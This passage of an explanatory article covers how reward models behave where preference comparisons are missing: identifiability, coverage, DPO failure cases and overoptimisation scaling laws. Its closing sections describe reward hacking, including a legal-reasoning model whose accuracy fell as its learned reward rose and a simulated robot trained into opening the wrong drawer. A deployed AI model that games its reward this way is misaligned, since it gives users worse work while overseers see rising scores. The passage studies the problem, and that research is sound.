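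DRIFT uses the complaints without trying to correct the imbalance. The rejected response in each pair is one that a user was unhappy with. The current policy writes the preferred response after reading the whole conversation, including the complaint, and an instruction to improve. DRIFT then trains the policy with direct preference optimisation, and the policy writes new preferred responses in each round.

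On WildBench, a benchmark of difficult requests from real users, two rounds of DRIFT raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 48.7 to 51.7 and that of a 14-billion-parameter one from 55.1 to 58.3. A rival method called SPIN, which uses responses users were satisfied with as the preferred half of each pair, lowered the smaller model's score to 37.9. These results suggest that developers can learn a good deal from dissatisfied users, but they don't show that complaints are more useful than praise, because the two methods differ in more than their source of feedback.

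However, DRIFT assumes that the new response in each pair is better than the one the user complained about, and no user has confirmed this. Survey statisticians call this imputation, which means filling in a missing answer with a plausible one. The benchmark gains suggest that the guesses are often good, but they provide little information about the users who never complained. To learn about those users, a developer could pick some of them at random and make a serious effort to get an answer, as survey organisations do with nonrespondents.

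## What a reward model infers where it has no comparisons

A reward model scores every behaviour it is given, even if labellers never compared anything similar. The unlearned region consists of behaviours whose reward the comparisons do not determine. Their scores depend on the training method and on the features the model learned in pretraining.

### What comparisons can identify

Comparisons can't detect a constant added to every reward, and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves that the constant can also differ between prompts. If we add an amount $k(x)$ to the reward of every response to prompt $x$, it cancels within each pair:

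$$\big(r(x, y_w) + k(x)\big) - \big(r(x, y_l) + k(x)\big) = r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)$$

Comparisons between responses to the same prompt can't establish whether a poem that scores 3 is better than tax advice that scores 1.

More data of the same kind would not remove this ambiguity. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions remain possible even with infinite data. They note that the ambiguity is harmless when all of these functions lead to the same result in practice. The prompt constants are harmless in RLHF because adding $k(x)$ changes the average reward of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. They would matter if a developer used one cut-off score for all prompts to decide which answers to show.

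Even for a single prompt, comparisons only determine the gap between two responses if a chain of comparisons links them. Suppose for now that each response has a separate score. If labellers compare A with B and C with D, we can add any number to the scores of both C and D without changing either gap, so the gap between A and C could be anything. If labellers also compare B with C, a chain connects all four. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each gap is 1. The gap between A and C is then 2, so A should beat C 88% of the time, even though nobody compared them.

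With a finite number of comparisons, a chain of comparisons between two responses isn't quite enough to determine the gap between their rewards. If A won every recorded comparison with B, a gap of 10 fits the data better than a gap of 5, and 20 fits better still, so no finite gap fits best. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model and its extensions* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) describes this as a drawback of the model, because its estimated probabilities can be exactly 0 or 1.

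If we draw an arrow from each response to every response it has beaten at least once, the classical condition for avoiding both problems is that we can get from any response to any other by following the arrows. According to *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022), Ford proved in 1957 that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a single best set of finite scores, once the arbitrary constant is fixed. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE in the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2021) also credits Zermelo, who published in 1929.

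Preference datasets rarely come close to meeting this condition. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast them with a public leaderboard that ranked 130 chatbots from 1.7 million comparisons, or more than 26,000 per chatbot. A typical preference dataset has about half as many comparisons as responses, because each response appears in only one pair. No chain of wins leads from the loser back to the winner, so if each response had its own independent score, the best-fitting gap in every pair would be infinite. A new response would have no score at all.

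Reward models avoid this by calculating every score from shared features. In the linear version described earlier, the reward is $\eta^\top \phi(x, y)$, and each comparison provides evidence about the weights $\eta$. These weights apply to all responses, so the model can score a response that nobody has compared. Sun and colleagues trace the idea of using shared features to a 1973 paper by Springall.

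In a linear reward model, the comparisons determine the weights only along the directions in which the paired responses differed. They determine the reward gap between two new responses if their feature difference is a linear combination of feature differences in the dataset. Otherwise, the gap depends on something besides the comparisons.

### Two features that always rise together

The simplest case has two features, length and correctness. Give an ordinary response the features (0, 0), and suppose that every pair in the dataset compares an ordinary response with one that is both longer and more correct, with features (1, 1). Labellers choose the longer, more correct response 88% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2. Writing $w_1$ for the weight on length and $w_2$ for the weight on correctness, the comparisons show that

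$$w_1 + w_2 = 2$$

and nothing more. Weights of (2, 0) reward only length, and weights of (0, 2) reward only correctness. Both fit the data perfectly.

Suppose the policy now writes a long, wrong response, with features (1, −1). The first set of weights gives it a score of 2 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = +2, and the second gives it 0 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = −2. The first reward model therefore predicts that people would prefer it to an ordinary response 88% of the time, and the second predicts 12%. Other weights that add up to 2 could give it any score. A million more pairs of the same kind would fix the sum more precisely without narrowing this range, and the two models could not be distinguished by testing them on held-out pairs from the same dataset. A modest number of comparisons between long, wrong responses and ordinary ones would be enough to estimate the correct score.

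The comparison about South Africa's president was of this kind, since GPT-4's answer was both longer and more accurate. Zhao gives a medical example in which a labeller prefers a cautious answer to a shorter one that leaves out an important caveat. The choice does not show how much the labeller valued caution and how much they disliked brevity, or which of two longer answers they would prefer.

### Positivity and latent positivity

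Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe the problem in terms of causal inference, the branch of statistics that asks what would have happened under a different treatment. In a drug trial, each patient either takes the drug or doesn't, and nobody observes the other outcome. In preference data, the "treatment" is the prompt and pair of responses that a labeller sees, and the outcome is their choice. Here $L(x; y, y')$ denotes the choice the labeller would make if shown responses $y$ and $y'$ to prompt $x$, with 1 meaning they prefer $y$. The dataset contains this choice only for the pairs that somebody saw.

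Three conditions together are enough to recover the average choice for every possible pair:

- **Consistency.** The recorded label is the choice that the labeller would make on seeing that pair.
- **Unconfoundedness.** What a labeller would prefer is unrelated to which prompts and responses they receive.
- **Positivity.** Every combination of a prompt and two responses has some chance of appearing, so that $0 < P(X = x, Y = y, Y' = y') < 1$.

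Under these conditions, the average choice equals the average label among people who saw the pair, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts that average into the reward gap. Positivity is like the pollster's rule that everyone in the target population should have some chance of being selected.

For text, positivity of this kind is of little use, because no dataset will contain more than a minute fraction of the possible pairs. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore replace it with two conditions on features. Latent sufficiency means that a limited set of features, such as topic, tone and accuracy, captures everything about a text that affects its reward. Latent positivity means that every combination of those features can occur:

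$$0 < P(Z^X = z^X,\; Z^T = z^T,\; Z'^T = z'^T) < 1$$

Here $Z^X$ stands for the features of the prompt, and $Z^T$ and $Z'^T$ stand for those of the two responses. If both conditions hold, along with consistency and unconfoundedness, one can use labelled texts to predict the choice between two unseen texts with the same features. A reward model could learn about a new essay this way, even if nobody has compared it with another.

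The length and correctness example violates latent positivity because no response in the dataset is long and wrong. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give more realistic cases: informal answers to professional questions are rare, and complete answers are seldom short.

Latent positivity is sufficient but not strictly necessary. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, so a pair of responses has over a million. But if the reward is a weighted sum of the features, ten kinds of pair can determine all the weights, as long as their feature differences are linearly independent. The model can then score the other combinations by adding up the weights.

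The reward may not be a simple sum. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that the ideal length of an answer depends on the task, since a summary should be more concise than a piece of creative writing. A reward model that learned only from summaries that people like brevity could be wrong about stories. To find out, someone has to compare stories of different lengths.

### An experiment with correlated features

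Features in real data are seldom perfectly correlated, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested what happens as the correlation increases. They used UltraFeedback, in which each response has scores for truthfulness and instruction-following. They simulated a labeller whose reward was one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score. The labeller chose the response with the higher reward and broke ties at random.

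The researchers built four training sets of 15,000 pairs. The correlation between the two responses' differences in truthfulness and in instruction-following was 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. They trained reward models on the texts and choices, without the underlying scores. They tested each model on new pairs with the same correlation as its training set, and on pairs in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

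| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar new pairs | Accuracy when the features conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy fell by almost 7 points on the conflicting pairs but hardly fell on similar pairs, so a developer who used only the ordinary test would have noticed little. The conflicting pairs were somewhat harder even for the model trained without correlation, so the correlation doesn't explain the whole difference between the two columns. But instruction-following counted three times as much as truthfulness, so a model that could recognise instruction-following would have got most of the conflicting pairs right even if it ignored truthfulness. In the full UltraFeedback dataset, the correlation between the two features is 0.63.

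A pair in which one response is better on both features has the same winner whatever the (positive) weights are. Only pairs in which the features conflict help to show how much each one counts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar calculate that if the differences follow a normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, the share of such pairs is

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

This share is 50% when the correlation is 0 and about 14% when it is 0.9. The model can still learn the right weights from the 14%, but it has fewer useful examples, and a few misleading ones can do more damage. The experiment therefore shows the effect of thin coverage, and with enough data the models could in principle have recovered. No amount of data would help in the example with length and correctness, where the gap is complete.

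### Users who write their own prompts

Some gaps come from the way labellers and prompts are matched. In many datasets, the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine a group of users that includes medical experts, who ask about specialised topics and like detailed, technical answers. The dataset then contains few opinions of technical answers from anyone but experts, so a reward model might predict that everybody likes jargon in answers to medical questions. The data violate unconfoundedness because the same trait, expertise, affects both the prompt and the preference.

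To learn what non-experts think of technical answers, the developer needs to know who the experts are and also needs comparisons in which non-experts judge those answers. A dataset can have a representative group of labellers and a wide range of prompts but still lack some combinations of labeller and prompt.

To test this, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used an extended version of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. The original has one set of comparisons judged for helpfulness and another judged for harmlessness, and the prompts in the two sets are quite different. Other researchers had added synthetic labels to each set for the other standard. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could therefore vary how often the labeller's goal matched the type of prompt, from 50%, where the two are independent, to 100%, as in the original dataset.

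Each training set had 30,000 comparisons, and every reward model received the labeller's goal as an input. The basic model processed the goal together with the text. A two-headed model computed shared features from the text and had a separate output for each goal. An adversarial version added a second network to predict the goal from the shared features, and training discouraged features that made the goal easy to predict. The table gives accuracy on mismatched cases, such as judging the harmlessness of answers to ordinary requests for help.

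| Training prompts that match the labeller's goal | Basic | Two-headed | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

When 10% of the training prompts were mismatched, the adversarial model did 3 points better than the basic one. When none were, it did slightly worse than the basic one, and all three models were close to guessing. A better design can help a model learn more from a few relevant comparisons, but here it could not make up for having none. Training on an even mix of matched and mismatched prompts lowered the adversarial model's accuracy on matched cases by only about 2 points, from 68.4% to 66.3%.

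The results probably understate the difficulty in practice, because the developer of a real chatbot doesn't usually know what each user was trying to judge. The mismatched labels are synthetic, so some of the errors may come from the labels rather than the models.

### How training chooses between equally good fits

When many reward functions fit the comparisons equally well, training still produces one of them. Which one often depends on regularisation, which adds a penalty to the loss to discourage extreme solutions. In the length and correctness example, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights would favour (1, 1), because 1² + 1² = 2, whereas (2, 0) and (0, 2) both give 4. The long, wrong response then scores 1 − 1 = 0, the same as an ordinary response, although no labeller judged the two to be equally good.

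The compromise also depends on how the features are scaled. Suppose the pretrained model represents length with numbers three times as large, so that the longer, more correct response has features (3, 1). The comparisons now require $3w_1 + w_2 = 2$, and the smallest weights that satisfy this are (0.6, 0.2). The long, wrong response has features (3, −1) and scores 1.8 − 0.2 = +1.6. If correctness had the larger numbers instead, the score would be −1.6. The labellers' choices are identical in all three cases, but the score changes because the penalty favours whichever feature the pretrained model represents with the largest numbers, since a small weight on that feature can fit the data.

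Training can have the same tendency without an explicit penalty. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, calculate how a single comparison changes the score of a response that is not in it. They assume that the pretrained features $\phi$ stay fixed and only the final weights change. If training takes a step of size $\alpha$ on a pair with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$, the score of another response $\bar{y}$ to a prompt $\bar{x}$ changes by

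$$\Delta r(\bar{x}, \bar{y}) = \alpha\, g\; \phi(\bar{x}, \bar{y})^\top \big(\phi(x, y_w) - \phi(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $g$ is the probability that the current reward model gives to the wrong choice. The score rises if the new response's features resemble the winner's more than the loser's, and falls if they resemble the loser's more.

With the original scaling, the winner differs from the loser by (1, 1), and the long, wrong response is (1, −1). Their dot product is 1 − 1 = 0, so training never changes the long, wrong response's score. If the weights start at (0.3, −0.1), the response scores 0.4 both before and after training, however many comparisons the developer uses. Training runs that start from different random weights will produce models that score this response differently, so disagreement between reward models can help reveal gaps.

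Razin and colleagues also prove that when the weights can fit every training pair, gradient descent (the standard method of taking small steps that reduce the loss) moves their direction towards that of the smallest weights that put each winner at least 1 point ahead of its loser. The proof assumes fixed features and one-word responses. Developers usually train the whole network, but the experiments also let the features change, and their results were in line with the theory.

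### What pretraining contributes

This dependence on pretrained features often helps. A pretrained language model tends to represent sentences with similar meanings in similar ways, so a preference learned from one wording carries over to another. Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They trained reward models to prefer four responses that expressed agreement over four that expressed disagreement, then gave them paraphrases of those responses. The reward models ranked every pair of paraphrases correctly.

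The result was very different for implicit reward models, which have no separate output for the score. They calculate it from the change in the probability that a language model gives to a response, as direct preference optimisation does. The researchers trained these models on the same comparisons, starting from the same language models. The implicit models also ranked all the original responses correctly, but their accuracy on the paraphrases was about 2%. They had learned to favour particular words, and making the words used for agreement in training more probable could make other ways of agreeing less probable.

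The contrast was less extreme in tests on ordinary data. After training on UltraFeedback, the standard reward models usually did better than the implicit ones on responses that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish, although the accuracy of both fell. On mathematics and code, the implicit models did as well or better. Neither kind therefore generalises better everywhere, and models trained on the same comparisons can score unseen responses differently depending on how they compute the score.

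Pretraining can also give a reward model preferences that the labellers never expressed. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" An earlier study found that a Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer trained both on the same preference data.

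The pattern also held when the team used 54 versions of the prompt. On the 27 that asked about something good, the Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships, such as "friends", lower. On the 27 that asked about something bad, such as "the worst thing ever", these differences were reversed. The underlying language models already differed in the same way before any reward training, in the probabilities they gave to the same words.

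To check that the preference data weren't responsible, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models narrowed for about the first third of training but never closed. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, more data reduced the gap, and roughly 100,000 comparisons largely removed it. That was not enough to remove the gap between either model and one based on Qwen. Another developer's pair of reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, but their training method deliberately preserved some of the original model's abilities, which may have preserved the difference too.

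Christian and colleagues did not measure how many comparisons in these datasets bear on love or freedom. Probably few do so directly, but the shrinking gap suggests that the comparisons provided some indirect evidence. One-word answers are also an unusual test because assistants normally write much more, though earlier work found similar patterns in somewhat longer responses. Even so, the controlled runs are strong evidence that the choice of base model affects scores that people might take for a summary of the labellers' preferences.

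### When the score depends on the mix of responses

When people's preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, a fitted reward can depend on how often each pair appears, even if the dataset covers every pair. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, show that such preferences can arise even when each individual is consistent. Suppose one person ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these majorities, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A.

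The best-fitting rewards are then a compromise, weighted toward the pairs that appear more often. Munos and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, the best Bradley-Terry fit correctly predicts each response's average chance of beating a response drawn from the training mix. The fit can still be wrong about individual pairs, and if it is, some other mix of the same responses would produce different reward gaps.

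A numerical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose people are evenly split between A and B, prefer A to C 90% of the time, and prefer B to C 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model cannot match all three figures, since equal rewards for A and B would mean that both beat C equally often. The best fit depends on how often C appears:

| Share of A, B and C among the sampled responses | Fitted reward gap between A and B | Predicted share who prefer A to B |
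|---|---|---|
| 49%, 49%, 2% | 0.02 | 51% |
| One third each | 0.44 | 61% |
| 5%, 5%, 90% | 1.53 | 82% |

In every row, people are evenly divided between A and B, and the dataset contains plenty of direct comparisons of the two. But A beats C more often than B does, and when C is common, the model fits this difference by giving A a much higher reward than B.

If preferences did follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model could represent them, changing the mix would affect only the precision of the estimates. Munos and colleagues suggest training a model that takes both responses as input and predicts which one people would prefer, so its predictions don't all have to fit a single set of scores. Such a model can represent an even split between A and B whatever the share of C, but it still has to extrapolate to pairs unlike any in its training data.

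In RLHF, the mix of responses changes as the policy learns. A reward model fitted to the starting policy's responses may no longer be the best fit for the trained policy's responses, even if labellers compared every kind of response the trained policy gives.

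## What happens when a model is trained against the reward

A reward model's mistakes about rare behaviours do little harm while the behaviours stay rare. Training against the reward can make them common.

In the earlier example, the reward model scored every response at 1, but the 2% missing from the comparisons had an average true reward of −5, so the model's average error was 0.12. If the share of these responses grows to 40% and nothing else changes, the error becomes 0.4 × 6 = 2.4, twenty times as large. The average true reward falls from 0.88 to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−5) = −1.4. The average learned reward is still 1, so a developer who watched only the learned reward would not notice the drop.

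### How training finds overrated responses

If the missing responses scored exactly the same as the others, training would have no reason to make them more common. But they only need to score slightly higher. The policy that best trades the learned reward against the KL penalty has a simple form:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\tau}$$

Training multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's score. With $\tau = 0.1$, an advantage of 0.35 points multiplies a response's odds by $e^{3.5}$, or about 33, which raises a probability of 2% to about 40%.

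Training also turns random errors into a bias. Suppose some missing responses are all equally good, and the reward model overrates half of them by 0.2 and underrates the other half by 0.2. The errors average zero under the reference policy. After training with $\tau = 0.1$, the overrated half is $e^4$, or about 55, times as common as the underrated half, so nearly all such responses from the policy are overrated ones. Underrating also does harm, since the policy gives up good behaviour. This is harder to notice because the underrated responses seldom appear.

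An inaccurate reward does not always make the model worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that is too high by the same amount everywhere. It still ranks the responses correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring one does no damage. The model gets worse when the errors are largest on the behaviours that training favours. Gaps in the comparisons make this more likely, because no labeller had a chance to correct the overrated responses.

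### Coverage coefficients

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, work out how much coverage different training methods need. They use the coverage coefficient, which is the largest ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the source of the data. They take that source to be the reference policy:

$$C = \max_{x, y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

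In the example above, each missing response becomes 20 times as likely, so $C = 20$.

The coefficient limits how much training can magnify the reward model's error. Writing $r^*$ for the true reward, the average squared error under the new policy is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[(r - r^*)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(r - r^*)^2\right] \le C\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[(r - r^*)^2\big]$$

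The example reaches this limit. Its squared error is 0.02 × 36 = 0.72 before training and 0.4 × 36 = 14.4 afterwards.

The strictest condition is global coverage, in which a single number $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ limits the ratio for every possible policy. For any response, there is a possible policy that always gives it, so the reference policy must give every response a probability of at least $1/C_{\mathrm{glo}}$. This is hard for a language model to meet. If each word in a 50-word response had an even chance of being chosen, the response would have a probability of about $10^{-15}$, and $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ would have to be at least $10^{15}$.

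A weaker condition, coverage within a KL ball, requires the ratio to stay below some number $C_\varepsilon$ only for policies whose average KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $\varepsilon$.

### Direct preference optimisation and the third response

Song and colleagues prove that direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs global coverage for any guarantee of good performance. DPO's implicit reward for a response is

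$$\tau \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Training raises this quantity for the winners in the dataset relative to the losers, and it never looks at responses outside the dataset.

The proof uses three responses, A, B and C. Suppose the reference policy gives A and B half the time each and never gives C, so C appears in no comparison. If A and B both have a true reward of 0, the best policy keeps the even split. With $\tau = 0.1$, a policy that gives A and B 18.4% of the time each has an implied reward for each of 0.1 × log(0.184/0.5), or about −0.1, which is very close to the true value. The two implied rewards are equal, as the true rewards are, so the DPO loss is the same as for the best policy. Yet this policy gives C the remaining 63% of the time.

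C could be any response, including one that every labeller would have rejected. Because the reference policy never produces C, the KL divergence is infinite, and so is the shortfall on the objective that DPO is meant to maximise.

The proof shows that the DPO loss can't rule out such a policy, but whether training produces one depends on how the network generalises. Song and colleagues also construct a case in which generalisation helps. The responses share features, as they do in a reward model, and DPO correctly raises the probability of the best response even though no comparison includes it.

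Real language models give almost every response some probability, so their divergence is finite, but it can still be large. Song and colleagues tested a hybrid method called HyPO, which adds a KL penalty to DPO and calculates it on fresh, unlabelled responses from the current policy. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model summarising Reddit posts, the KL divergence fell from 69 with DPO to 49 with HyPO, and the win rate, judged by GPT-4, rose from 44% to 51%. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the divergence fell from 45 to 27 and the win rate rose from 42% to 46%. Both methods used the same labelled comparisons, so the gains came from checking what the policy did outside them. HyPO still did worse than PPO, and Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better.

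### Why online training needs less coverage

PPO and similar methods are online, meaning that the policy keeps generating responses during training and the algorithm scores them. The penalty therefore applies to whatever responses the policy gives, including C if it starts giving C.

The argument requires the learned reward to stay between some limits, $-R'$ and $R'$. The trained policy must do at least as well on the penalised objective as the reference policy, which has a divergence of zero. It can gain at most $2R'$ in reward by changing, so it can't afford a penalty larger than that:

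$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \frac{2R'}{\tau}$$

Song and colleagues then show that coverage within a KL ball of this size is enough to keep the trained policy's shortfall at most proportional to $C_\varepsilon$ times the square root of the reward model's mean squared error. If a reward model could give C an unlimited score, online training would fail in the same way as DPO, but developers commonly clip or rescale rewards.

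The guarantee is weaker than it sounds. With $R' = 5$ and $\tau = 0.1$, the KL limit is 100, which allows enormous changes. Even a small divergence can hide a large coverage coefficient, because KL is an average over responses and the coefficient is a maximum. Raising a group of responses from 2% to 40% produces a KL divergence of about 0.9 and a ratio of 20. Raising a single response from 1 in 220,000 to 10% produces the same divergence, but the ratio is 22,000. In general, the ratio for a response can be as high as

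$$\exp\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right)$$

so the danger is greatest for responses that are almost absent at first and still fairly uncommon after training. A developer who sampled 200,000 responses from the reference policy would expect to see the 1-in-220,000 response about once. With $\tau = 0.1$, it needs to score only about 1 point above the others to reach 10%.

For this reason, Song and colleagues doubt that a KL penalty is enough when the data cover only the best policy. Earlier work handles such data with pessimistic rewards, which give low scores to responses the data cover poorly, but the algorithm requires too much computation for large language models.

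### Measuring overoptimisation

Overoptimisation occurs when training keeps raising the learned reward while true quality stalls or falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurements. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They then optimised against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold one.

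They used PPO and also best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. With either method, the gold score rose and then fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ the later losses. The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose it using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger reward models had smaller values of $\beta$, so they could withstand more optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models hardly did better than chance.

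Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to the policy leaving the range of responses on which the reward model was trained, an explanation that fits coverage error well. They reason that if the reward model's errors were only well-behaved independent noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the learned reward but would never fall. In their example, a reward model that has learned to prefer longer answers keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. This explanation is an interpretation, because they did not check which responses caused the fall.

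In these experiments, adding a KL penalty didn't change the gold score reached at a given divergence, so the penalty worked like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

DPO shows a similar pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of a gold reward and found that the reinforcement-learning curve fitted them well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. According to a review, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the decline can begin before the first pass through the data is complete.

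### How much optimisation the comparisons can support

More comparisons should allow more optimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model. Each response has an independent true reward, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $p$ of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the gain in true reward is at most

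$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The first limit comes from the divergence and holds whatever the data, while the second comes from coverage. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and provide no information about the rest, so the best estimate for any other response is still the overall average. The policy can only gain by picking good responses from those that were compared, and the best of $N$ random draws improves very slowly as $N$ grows. If $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the second limit by only 37%. Ten times as much data justifies adding about 2.3 to the KL budget.

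A sensible reward in this model gives uncompared responses the average score, so extra optimisation neither helps nor harms. A real reward model extrapolates and may score some of these responses well above average, in which case extra optimisation can do harm.

Experiments testing the rule used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. The reward models were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons from up to 1,000 prompts and evaluated on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. The highest gold score reached with each reward model rose in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained 95% to 99% of the variation. For the smallest reward model, $\log M$ fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than that the growth is slow.

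This experiment doesn't test what happens when a kind of behaviour is missing. The compared responses and the test responses came from the same language model, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, trained policies against a reward model with 8 billion parameters. They compared a frozen reward model with one that they updated throughout training and that took the policy's internal activations as an extra input. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general requests, the length-adjusted win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was 22.9% at the start, 29.5% after training against the frozen reward model and 35.6% after training against the updated one. Training the original reward model further on existing comparisons before the policy training raised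 the win rate only to 31.5%.

Updating the reward model along with the policy therefore seems to help. But training against a frozen reward model still produced a substantial improvement, with no sign of the fall that Gao and colleagues measured. The updates also used no new human judgements. Huang and colleagues treated the responses that the reward model scored highest and lowest as winner and loser, so an error in an unlearned region could persist or even grow.

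In other cases the fall is steep. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a small legal-reasoning model whose accuracy on 84 test questions dropped from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of training, while its learned reward rose. By the end, on a larger test of 320 questions, 141 answers had gone from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. The answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. The logged KL divergence at step 45 was 0.007. If that were the divergence for whole answers, accuracy should have changed by at most about 6 percentage points under ordinary sampling, so the figure is probably an average per token. A small KL is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it was measured per token or per answer.

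### Robots that open the wrong drawer

A policy can exploit a gap in the reward while its performance improves. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, which estimates from a video whether the robot has followed the instruction. The simulator recorded what actually happened, including whether the robot had opened the upper drawer by mistake.

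Before this training, the robot succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another learned reward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's record of success | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The rise of 1.6 points in the last row is within the margin of error. On a real robot arm, the rate of wrong-drawer failures was 8% before training, 24% after training with Robometer and 10% after training with the simulator's record.

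Two common checks would have missed the problem. The first was success, which went up. The second was Robometer's accuracy on the initial policy, where it scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. That figure was high because most failures made little progress and were easy to recognise. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time.

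Luo and colleagues explain the result with the exponential formula given earlier. If $p(c)$ is the share of attempts with outcome $c$, then under weak optimisation

$$\frac{\partial \log p(c)}{\partial (1/\tau)} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]$$

An outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts. Here successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. Both successes and wrong-drawer failures therefore became more common, while ordinary failures became less common. Wrong-drawer failures increased even though they scored slightly lower than successes. In a few simpler training setups with stronger optimisation, they came to dominate and the success rate fell, as in the classic curve.

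The rule also correctly predicted the results of a second task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube on a block and ignore a similar cube nearby. The two cubes competed directly, so the relevant comparison was between their average scores. Before training, Luo and colleagues predicted that Robometer would encourage stacking the wrong cube in one of three arrangements. After training, the rate of stacking the wrong cube had risen from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fallen from 18% to zero in the other two.

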